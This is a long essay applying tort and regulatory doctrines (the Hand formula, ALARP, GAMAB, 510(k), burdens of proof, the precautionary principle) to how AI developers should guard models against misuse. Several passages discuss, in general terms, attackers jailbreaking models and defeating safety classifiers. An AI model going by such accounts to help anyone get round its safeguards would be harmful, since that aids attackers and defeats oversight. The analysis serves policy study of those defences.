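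Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours because the harbour was crowded and busy in wartime. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might properly decide that.

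Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose that monitoring a model for misuse costs a developer $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. The monitoring prevents 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, of expected harm a year. This is more than the $5 million cost, so the formula requires the developer to monitor, even if no other developer does.

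Suppose a second team of reviewers would cost another $5 million and cut the chance by a further 0.02 points. The team would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so the formula does not require it. Reasonable care therefore leaves some avoidable risk in place.

The burden should include what a precaution costs honest users. If the monitoring also led the developer to suspend innocent customers, costing them $6 million a year, the total burden would be $11 million and the formula would no longer require the monitoring. The developer could then look for a monitoring method that made fewer mistakes.

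### When the probability is unknown or the loss too large

A harbour authority can count how often barges break loose, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted catastrophes. In the invented case, suppose experts' estimates of how much the monitoring reduces the yearly chance of harm range from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. The expected saving then ranges from $1 million to $100 million, so the formula gives no clear answer.

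It can still narrow the question. The monitoring pays for itself if it cuts the chance by at least 0.05 percentage points, because 0.0005 × $10 billion is $5 million. Experts who cannot agree on the exact reduction may still agree on whether it is above 0.05 points. They would have to revisit their answer, though, because the monitoring may become less effective as attackers learn how it works.

This approach works poorly when the possible loss is very large. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion if each life were valued at $10 million. Monitoring at $5 million a year would then be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in 200,000. No experiment could detect so small a reduction, but a developer could hardly rule it out for any sensible precaution. The formula would therefore require almost every precaution that might help. It might even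 require withholding the model, unless losing the public benefits of a release counted as a large enough burden.

A different problem arises when the loss exceeds what the developer could pay. Suppose the developer in the original example would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion. The monitoring still prevents $10 million of expected harm, but it reduces the developer's expected payments by only 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million. The developer would save money by breaking the rule. The formula still describes what a reasonable firm would do, but the threat of damages gives this developer too little reason to do it.

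Insurance could help if insurers insisted on good safeguards, a possibility that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines for leading AI developers. But an insurer who covers losses only up to a limit has little reason to care about harm beyond it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), excerpted in The ALI Adviser, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse, particularly since society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. The example above supports him on catastrophic misuse, but liability should work better for ordinary cybercrime, where a company can pay for the damage.

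### What would be a reasonable alternative design?

American product-liability law has a related test for design defects. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Not every state follows this test, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. But the test is also useful outside court, because a critic who applies it must say what the developer should have built instead.

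An AI safeguard has several possible alternative designs. The developer could have blocked more requests with the same classifier, or used one that judges an answer in the context of the whole conversation, as Cunningham and colleagues' newer system does. It could have offered help with virology only to users whose identity it had checked. If a rival already uses such a design and customers still buy its model, the design is clearly feasible. Withholding the model is harder to call an alternative design, because it leaves no product.

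Hindsight can make this test too easy to meet, because engineers can usually build a filter that would have stopped a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic did so within weeks of the dispute over Fable 5, but the filter also flagged more innocent requests. A fair comparison covers how each design handles all the attacks a developer could have expected and how it affects honest users. The *Restatement* similarly does not count an alternative design for a physical product as reasonable if it would introduce other dangers that are equally great.

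The comparison is harder when attackers adapt. If a car's fuel tank explodes in a collision, engineers can work out whether a tank in another position would have survived. But an attacker who is blocked may try another method. Suppose ten known jailbreaks work against the original design, and the alternative blocks only the one the attacker used. If he would then have tried the other nine, the alternative would only have delayed him by an afternoon. A design that blocked all ten, or caught him after his third attempt, would have made a real difference.

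A developer may also argue that the user who jailbroke the model, not the developer, caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that this defence may depend on whether the developer had sufficient safeguards against jailbreaking. If so, deciding who caused the harm still requires judging the quality of the design.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law demands more than the Hand formula. Firms must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), arose after an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that a 1911 Act required the Board to make the roof and sides of every such road secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive, according to the Barbados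 Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

The Court of Appeal rejected the Board's defence. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible", so the law did not require every possible precaution. An owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a measure only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

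The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still bases its guidance on this judgment, although SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim from before the main modern statute of 1974. HSE describes the test as a bias on the side of safety. It has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, but it reports rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into a power station. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to 3 times its benefits. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 if the risk was low and 10 if it was high.

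The table applies the standards to four invented precautions, using a factor of 10 for ALARP.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Custom | Hand formula | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which every rival uses | $2m | $30m | Required | Required | Required |
| Monitoring, which few rivals use | $5m | $10m | Not required | Required | Required |
| A second team of reviewers, which no rival has | $5m | $2m | Not required | Not required | Required |
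| Staff reading every biology conversation | $100m | $1m | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Even ALARP does not require the last precaution, because it costs a hundred times what it saves. But with a disproportion factor of 2, ALARP would not require the second team either, so the choice of factor matters as much as the choice of standard.

Two features of ALARP would suit AI well. First, both HSE and ONR, the nuclear regulator, disregard whether a particular firm can afford a measure, so a small developer with a dangerous model would have to meet the same standard as a large one. Second, the standard rises with technology. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good practice, and that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about tools that outperform people at an acceptable cost. A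 cheap first-stage classifier that lets a developer screen all its traffic could therefore make such screening a duty.

Other features fit less well. HSE counts only the sacrifice of the firm that takes the precaution, but much of the burden of over-blocking falls on users. A developer might lose few customers by blocking most innocent biology questions, so ALARP, read literally, could require the developer to block them however much of users' time this wasted. HSE does count against a measure any risk from the same hazard that the measure shifts onto others. If a cyber classifier stopped defenders from repairing software, the resulting attacks would count against it. But blocking a student's innocent question creates no such safety risk, so an AI version of the rule should count users' losses explicitly.

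HSE also accepts that a business may occasionally need a dangerous option to achieve its essential purpose. A developer would find it hard to argue that answering everybody's questions about virology is essential to a general-purpose model, because Fable 5 is useful for most other purposes without dual-use virology.

The bias towards safety partly makes up for poor estimates, and HSE would give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. That supports a high factor for biological misuse. But in the monitoring example, the highest estimate of the benefit was a hundred times the lowest, and a factor of 10 cannot cover that range. HSE says that a firm cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to show it has done enough, and it expects firms to test how far the result depends on their assumptions.

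ALARP also doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that has taken every reasonably practicable measure meets the standard even if its model still adds five successful attacks a year. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk, above which they normally refuse to permit an activity whatever its benefits. An AI regulator would need a similar limit.

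### At least as good as the old system

A regulator can avoid many of these calculations by comparing a new system with the one it replaces. The European rail principle mentioned earlier, known as GAMAB (from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), works this way. "Globally" means that a new railway system may be worse than a comparable existing one in one respect if it makes up for this in another. For example, a driverless train may introduce software faults if it removes enough human errors.

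The principle works well for railways because a new train does much the same job as an old one, and operators have long records of accidents. A new AI model may be able to do far more than its predecessor, and a more capable model needs better safeguards to be as safe. Suppose that 100 attackers try to misuse the old model each year, 10 of them defeat its safeguards, and 5% of those 10 then succeed with the model's help. That is 0.5 attacks a year. If the new model has equally robust safeguards but 20% of the people who defeat them succeed, it leads to 2 attacks a year, four times as many. To be as safe as the old model, it would need safeguards that only 2.5 attackers in 100 could defeat.

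Trading one risk against another also needs limits. If a developer could offset a higher risk of epidemics with a large reduction in petty fraud, the total risk might look unchanged while the worst outcome became more likely. A regulator should therefore apply the principle separately to biological misuse and to cyberattacks.

The United States uses a similar comparison for most medical devices of moderate risk. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates from 1976, a manufacturer can show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This spares manufacturers from repeating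 expensive trials for every small improvement.

But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products that the FDA never fully assessed. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip through a chain of 95 devices over more than five decades. Its manufacturer recalled the hip in 2010, after roughly one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. One failed hip cannot show how often such chains lead to unsafe devices. But in 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that the procedure could not reliably establish safety, because most of the original devices had never been reviewed for safety. The committee recommended replacing the procedure.

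As with marginal risk, small increases can accumulate along a chain even if every comparison is honest. Suppose tests cannot detect an increase in risk of 5% or less, and each new product is 5% more dangerous than the last. Every product passes, but after fourteen steps the risk has nearly doubled. AI developers release new models every few months, so they could reach fourteen steps much sooner than makers of hip implants. Their tests are probably also less precise.

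A regulator could limit this drift by comparing each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. The fourteenth model would then have to be about as safe as the first. The regulator should also reject a predecessor as a reference if someone has since found a serious jailbreak for it, because matching its safeguards would mean matching their known flaw.

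## Who should have to prove what

A regulator who has chosen a standard still has to decide whether a particular model meets it. Suppose the regulator allows a model to add at most one successful attack a year to the post-AI baseline, and the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the model stays within that limit. Whether the developer may release the model depends on who bears the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be.

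### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker or lose. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* explains that the burden of production is much easier to meet. A researcher might meet it with a recording of a working jailbreak, but would need far more to persuade a regulator that the model is too dangerous to sell.

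The two burdens can fall on different parties. A textbook summary of criminal law, *§ 4.05 Key Points*, gives the example of self-defence. In some places the accused must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

The standard of proof is how confident the decision-maker must be, and it depends on the kind of case. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more probable than not. Lawyers conventionally treat the civil standard as a probability above 50%, though *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) argues for a ratio of probabilities instead. If there is a 60% chance that the model is within the limit, a developer who bears the burden of persuasion meets the 50% threshold, but a critic who bears it does not, because the chance that the model exceeds the limit is only 40%.

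Under a rebuttable presumption, a decision-maker treats one fact as true once somebody has proved another, unless the other side rebuts it. For example, a regulator might presume that a model is unsafe to release if it can guide a novice through making a virus. Under the traditional American rule, which the handbook *Sources of Proof* (2014) calls the "bursting bubble" approach, a presumption shifts only the burden of production and disappears once the other side offers contrary evidence. Under an alternative rule, it also shifts the burden of persuasion. The 1,700 hours of testing in which Cunningham and colleagues found no universal jailbreak would probably be enough to remove the presumption under the traditional rule, but might not persuade a regulator that the safeguards were adequate, as the alternative rule would require.

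Rules about the burden of proof determine the outcome when neither side can prove much, as in most disputes about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

Courts usually put the burden of proof on the person who sues, because a lawsuit disturbs the existing order, as the State Bar of Michigan explains. This doesn't settle who should bear the burden for AI, because both sides can disturb the existing order: a developer by releasing a new model, and a government by stopping a lawful business from selling one.

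### The costs of the two mistakes

One way to choose a burden and a standard is to compare the costs of being wrong. Let L be the loss from releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, B the benefits lost by withholding a model with adequate ones, and p the probability that the safeguards are adequate. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × B. Release is the better choice when

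(1 − p) × L < p × B, or p > L / (L + B).

If L is four times B, the threshold is 4B / 5B, or 80%. If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 99B / 100B, or 99%.

| L compared with B | Release if adequacy is more likely than | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | Critics must prove inadequacy to 80% |
| Equal | 50% | The side more likely to be right wins |
| 4 times as large | 80% | The developer must prove adequacy to 80% |
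| 99 times as large | 99% | The developer must prove adequacy to 99% |

The formula therefore sets both the burden of persuasion and the standard. People who seem to disagree about who should prove what may instead disagree about the sizes of L and B.

L is the expected loss, not the worst case, because inadequate safeguards may never lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and withholding the model would cost $250 million. If inadequate safeguards have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the epidemic, L is $1 billion and the standard is 80%. If the chance is about 1 in 40, the standard is 99%. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

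Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that sensible versions of both principles require regulators to consider how bad each of the two mistakes would be. But he thinks nobody can credibly determine this for foundation models, because the models have so many uses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also names AI as a field where people may be unable to assign probabilities. The Living Library's *Knightian Uncertainty*, which reproduces his summary, warns that eliminating the worst case in such situations may have serious downsides or eliminate potential "miracles". The formula is still useful, because a person who demands 99% certainty has to explain why one mistake is 99 times as bad as the other.

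### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats both mistakes as permanent. A regulator can end a delay, but nobody can recall the parameters of an open-weight model, so a developer should have to meet a higher standard before releasing them. A closed model falls in between, because its developer can withdraw it but cannot take back the help that attackers have already received. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Lawfare warns that regulatory mistakes become obstacles that outlast the technology they were meant for, and recommends rules of limited duration. A restriction that expires unless the government renews it would reduce that danger.

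Delaying release can also provide better evidence, but only if the time is used for testing. Suppose withholding a capability for a year costs $120 million if its safeguards are adequate, releasing it costs $480 million if they are inadequate, and they are 85% likely to be adequate. This is above the formula's 80% threshold for release, and releasing has an expected cost of $72 million, against $102 million for withholding. Now suppose that a month of further tests would catch half of all inadequate safeguards and never reject adequate ones. The delay costs $10 million if the safeguards are adequate, or $8.5 million on average. There is also a 7.5% chance that the safeguards are inadequate but pass the tests, which adds $36 million to the expected cost. Testing first therefore has an expected cost of $44.5 million, lower than that of either option in the formula.

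Evidence is also easier for a developer to get than for an outside critic. A developer can switch off its safeguards one at a time, search its usage logs and test versions that the public never sees. A critic can test only the public version and may lose his account for trying. If a test costs the developer $100,000 and the critic $1 million, making the critic run it wastes $900,000, and he may not have the money. This is a good reason to give developers at least the burden of production, whatever the values of L and B.

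Finally, the formula treats the quality of the safeguards as fixed, although the standard of proof can change it. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) studied how strong the evidence should be before a court holds someone liable, and found a tradeoff between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct. A demanding standard for AI might likewise lead one developer to build better safeguards and another to abandon a useful model because it could not meet the standard.

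### The case for giving developers the burden

The argument for making developers prove safety usually runs as follows:

1. Developers create the risk by building and releasing the model.
2. They hold most of the information about it.
3. They profit from the release, while strangers bear much of the harm.
4. Therefore they should have to show that the model is safe enough before they release it.

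Premise 1 needs some qualification, because the attacker, not the developer, intends the harm. But an attacker can use a closed model only because its developer chose to offer it. The premise is most convincing when the model gives help that nobody else offers, and it weakens as that help becomes easier to get elsewhere.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the opacity of AI systems can make it very hard for victims to prove what caused their injury, and that the law should ease their burden. The burden of proof also affects how much information exists, because a company that doesn't have to prove its product is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) observed that American law left the government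 to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and that basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in products such as cookware and toys.

Premise 3 supports scepticism about a developer's evidence, which is a little different from giving the developer the burden of proof. A developer that must prove its model safe has a strong incentive to choose favourable tests. Raman and colleagues, who also want developers to demonstrate safety, therefore say that governments must build the capacity to check their claims.

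*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes a system of regulation based on this argument. Regulators would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, where reactor designs must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

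The illustrative limits have no stated time period, and it is unclear whether they apply to one model or to the whole industry. If each of 100 models carried a separate yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Compliance with such limits is also extremely hard to prove. Even 300,000 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, at 95% confidence, and nobody can run trials of an epidemic. Reactor engineers can estimate risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable figures exist for what terrorists will do.

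Besides such trials, Wasil and colleagues would also accept evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the developer's readiness for emergencies. They treat poor understanding of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed by a fault that earlier flights had survived. Feynman wrote that those earlier flights did not guarantee the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the fault. For the same reason, a year without an AI-assisted epidemic is weak evidence of safety.

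### Versions of the precautionary principle

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, but the name covers several rules. The Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It lets governments act under uncertainty but doesn't specify who must prove what. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts that burden on whoever proposes the activity.

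In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) describes four versions of the principle that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The table applies them to a model with a dangerous capability.

| Version | What it would mean for the model |
|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about the harm does not stop the regulator from acting |
| Margin of safety | The regulator sets limits stricter than the point at which it expects harm |
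| Best available technology | The developer must use the best available safeguards unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibitory | The developer may not release the model unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |

Only the last two put the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer fails to meet it, one requires better safeguards and the other bars release of the model altogether.

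The principle began in environmental policy, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that it has since spread to public health and dangerous technologies in general. A bill in the Hawaii legislature applies it to AI and expressly requires innovators to prove that they cause no harm. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the bill with alarm.

### The case against

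The most familiar objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody can prove a negative. A developer cannot show that no attacker will ever find a jailbreak, however long it tests. Sunstein writes that strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to impose "a burden of proof that cannot be met" on activities such as nuclear power and the genetic modification of food. This objection defeats any rule that demands proof of no risk, but it is much weaker against a rule that asks for reasonable confidence that the risk is below a limit. Sunstein also says that everything depends on what the party with the burden must show.

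Delay can also harm people. Sunstein's example is the "drug lag", in which long testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from people who need them. He concludes that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids both regulating and not regulating when each can cause deaths. Likewise, withholding a model that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals but also from a hospital that could have used it to repair its systems, and a regulator who counts only the attacks overlooks the risk to the hospital.

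A heavy burden of proof can benefit incumbents because much of the cost of meeting it is fixed. A safety study that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40% at one with $50 million. Sunstein adds that interest groups use precaution strategically, as European farmers did against American rivals who grew genetically modified crops. This objection is a good reason to spare ordinary models a heavy burden, but it is less persuasive for a model that could help start an epidemic, since a small company's model would be just as dangerous as a large one's.

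A more basic objection is that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom should have to justify it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, defends "permissionless innovation", meaning that innovators should not need approval in advance. In the institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he complains that precaution treats algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". The analogy is strained, because the presumption of innocence protects people from punishment, and waiting for permission to sell a product is not punishment. Thierer also allows an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, so much of the disagreement is about whether a particular model poses such a threat.

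In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who was also first author on the six-step framework for marginal risk, argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts companies instead of the criminals responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. The government later lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

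They also doubt that regulators can base restrictions on probabilities. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued in an earlier essay that estimates of AI risk have no foundation comparable to the actuarial data behind insurance prices. They propose resilience instead, which means helping society withstand attacks from any source. For example, governments could track access to dangerous materials or pay people to report flaws in the software that schools and hospitals use.

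### The best replies

Sachs gives the best answer to the charge of paralysis. He defends strong precaution as a rebuttable presumption in favour of regulation, applied only to serious threats, and he rejects any demand for zero risk. Legislators could let a company rebut the presumption by proving that its product's benefits outweigh its costs. An AI developer could then present evidence about the hospital as well as the attackers, and the regulator would have to weigh both. The developer would still have to estimate benefits that nobody has measured, but some developers could meet that burden.

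Supporters of precaution can also answer the point about delay. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from regulating too late often grows exponentially, while the harm from acting early often grows only linearly. If a computer worm doubles the number of infected machines every day, responding ten days late means dealing with about 1,000 times as many. Another month of tests means losing roughly one more month of benefits. The argument is strongest for worms and contagious diseases, and it does little to justify strict rules against ordinary fraud.

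Developers may say that they cannot predict how people will misuse a model, yet argue that its benefits will outweigh its risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against presuming that developers can predict good outcomes accurately but not bad ones. Anyone who asks a regulator to count uncertain benefits should accept the same kind of evidence about uncertain harms.

The opponents' best reply to premise 2 is that the law can make developers hand over the information they hold and still place the burden of persuasion on someone else. Resilience also protects people against models that no domestic rule can reach, such as an open-weight model from abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to provide a delay of a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models catch up.

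Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they concede that the US government has done little to build resilience so far. A regulator deciding about a model today has to judge it against existing defences. If a model offers help with pandemic pathogens that no other model does, the possible loss is so large and hard to reverse that the developer should bear the burden of persuasion. Placing that burden on the developer is much harder to justify for a coding assistant that sometimes helps with fraud. So somebody must show which kind of model is at issue.

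### Dividing the burden

Each side can bear the burden on a different question. For chemicals, Sachs proposed "precautionary triggers", which would subject the most hazardous classes to closer review, and "regulatory offramps", which would let a manufacturer keep selling such a chemical if it showed that people could use it safely. An equivalent scheme for AI might have three steps:

1. The state shows that a model has a dangerous capability.
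2. The developer shows that its safeguards are adequate.
3. After release, anyone who wants the model restricted shows that a jailbreak is serious.

The standard of proof at step 1 can be fairly low, because at this stage the developer loses only the right to release without explanation. Strong results on tests for dangerous capabilities, run with the model's safeguards off, should be enough. This step spares the makers of ordinary models from having to prove anything. But the developer may hold the only good evidence, and could avoid having to explain a release by never testing for dangerous capabilities. The state therefore needs either access to the model or a rule that a model is presumed to have the capability if its developer refuses to test for it.

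At step 2, the cost-of-error formula can guide the choice of a standard of proof, such as 80% for some cyber capabilities and 99% for the worst biological ones. If the presumption of danger shifts only the burden of production, which is the duty to present some evidence, a developer could satisfy it with one respectable test. For irreversible harms, the presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker.

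The burden moves to the challenger at step 3 because every model will eventually have a jailbreak. If the developer had to prove its whole case again after each one, a single screenshot of a jailbreak could keep a product off the market. The challenger might have to show that the jailbreak works on many requests, that it gives help existing tools do not, and that real attackers could use it. If each point is 70% likely and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.7³, or about 34%. A regulator who checked each point separately against a 50% standard would accept all three and wrongly conclude that the jailbreak was probably serious.

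An outside researcher cannot safely or lawfully test whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus. A fair rule would therefore give the researcher only the burden of production, which means supplying a jailbreak that others can reproduce and a plausible account of the harm. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the harm is small or that it has fixed the problem. A government with its own laboratories and security experts should have to prove more than a lone researcher.

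*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that developers should be able to blame a user for jailbreaking their model only if the attempt was sophisticated. A crude jailbreak that gets dangerous help from a model should also justify action on less evidence than a sophisticated one would, because many more people could find it.

The regulator has options between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with further research for weak evidence, public disclosure for somewhat stronger evidence and regulatory controls for even stronger evidence. The regulator might require the developer to investigate a credible report of a jailbreak within days and, if the jailbreak is confirmed, to stop the model from helping with one subject. The regulator would need strong evidence of broad and serious harm to withdraw the whole model.

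### How a baseline can shift the burden

The choice of baseline can shift the burden of proof without anyone saying so. If a model must be shown to be safe, a developer with inconclusive evidence has not met the requirement, but if a model is acceptable unless someone shows that it is worse than existing ones, the developer can release it on the same evidence.

Suppose researchers give 100 novices an existing model and another 100 a new one, and five people in each group complete a dangerous task. The developer reports no difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about six percentage points lower with the new model to one about six points higher, so the new model might more than double the success rate. Whoever has the burden of proof fails to meet it, whether that is a critic who has to prove that the new model is more dangerous or a developer who has to prove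 that it adds no more than two points. The developer would need about 900 people in each group to prove that.

Small trials favour whichever side does not bear the burden of proof. A developer who wants to release a model therefore has an incentive to run a small trial, or none, if critics bear the burden, and a large one if the developer bears it.

Kapoor and Narayanan use a baseline of this kind for cyberattacks. Society coped with automated tools for finding software flaws without extraordinary restrictions, so they ask whether the added abilities of language models call for such restrictions now. The question is reasonable, but it puts the burden on supporters of restrictions to show that the new models are different. They can reply that finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and that Mythos 5 can reportedly exploit flaws too.

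Comparing a safeguard with a perfect one shifts the burden of proof the other way. If the rule is that no jailbreak may succeed, a critic needs only one working example to show that the safeguard fails, and the developer has no chance to show that that jailbreak is harmless.

Regulators can avoid these hidden shifts by stating the baseline, the tolerance, the burden of proof and the standard of proof separately. A rule might require the developer to show, with 80% confidence, that its model will add no more than one successful attack a year to what existing models make possible. A rule that only requires a model to be "no worse than existing models" doesn't specify who must prove this or how confidently.

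## Where the law puts the burden

Lawmakers had to decide who bears the burden of proof for dangerous products long before AI. Some statutes make a regulator show that a product is dangerous before restricting it, and others make the producer show that it is safe before selling it. Both kinds are old enough that researchers have estimated some of their costs. Most AI laws now in force or about to take effect mainly require developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risk, without assigning either burden.

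### When the regulator must prove danger

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. It relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no exposure was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. OSHA didn't ask for comments on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

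The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Four of the five justices in the majority held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car unsafe. They said OSHA had to find that the old limit left workers at significant risk before tightening it. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show this was more likely than not. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that this made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

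OSHA could meet this burden even if the risk was small, because a small risk can still be significant. The three justices thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. OSHA had to be more than 50% sure that the risk was significant, but it didn't have to be that sure that any particular worker would die. It could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator might have to show that a model probably adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic, which is much easier than showing that an epidemic is likely.

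OSHA might have met this burden with the industry's own figures. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. This is half the risk in the justices' example, but OSHA could have argued that it was significant. Instead it dismissed the estimate and insisted that it had to choose the most protective limit.

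OSHA imposed the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after making the required finding. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, two public health researchers, estimated in 1989 that workplace exposures above that limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The burden of proof can't explain the whole delay, since OSHA took seven years to act after the ruling.

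The EPA faced a heavier burden when it tried to ban asbestos. It had spent ten years on the rule, and its expert panel had reviewed more than 100 studies. The law let it act against "unreasonable" risks, but only with the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a regulator must prove more to justify a ban than to justify a restriction. The EPA had to show that no milder option, such as warning labels or stricter workplace rules, would reduce the risk enough.

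The court also criticised the EPA's baseline. The agency had compared a ban on asbestos manufacture with no further regulation, and had refused to consider workplaces that used the dust controls already available. This made the ban look more beneficial than it was. If a ban would prevent 200 deaths and better dust controls would prevent 150, the ban would prevent only 50 more than the controls. The same comparison matters in deciding whether to withdraw an AI model when blocking one subject might be enough.

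The court also objected that the EPA had declined to weigh the harm that likely substitutes for asbestos might do, even though some of them also caused cancer. The court concluded that the agency could not be sure its ban would make workplaces safer. This objection resembles the displacement argument about attackers who switch models.

The EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 lives if it discounted future benefits, or 202 if it didn't, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. At 148 lives, that is about $3 million to $5 million for each life saved. But the ban on asbestos pipe would have saved only about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each. The average cost was reasonable even though some of the bans were very poor value, which supports the court's demand for a closer analysis of each product. But this doesn't show that the EPA should have left every use legal while it did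 that analysis.

Rothschild (2024) reports that the EPA never again tried to use this power to ban a chemical. The EPA's estimate of lives saved gives a rough upper bound on the harm from losing the asbestos ban over the 13 years it studied, though manufacturers abandoned most uses anyway. More harm may have come from the absence of bans that the agency never attempted, but nobody can count those reliably. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

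### When the producer must prove safety

American drug companies have had to submit evidence of safety since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. At first, though, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 only by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. In countries that allowed the drug, it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies.

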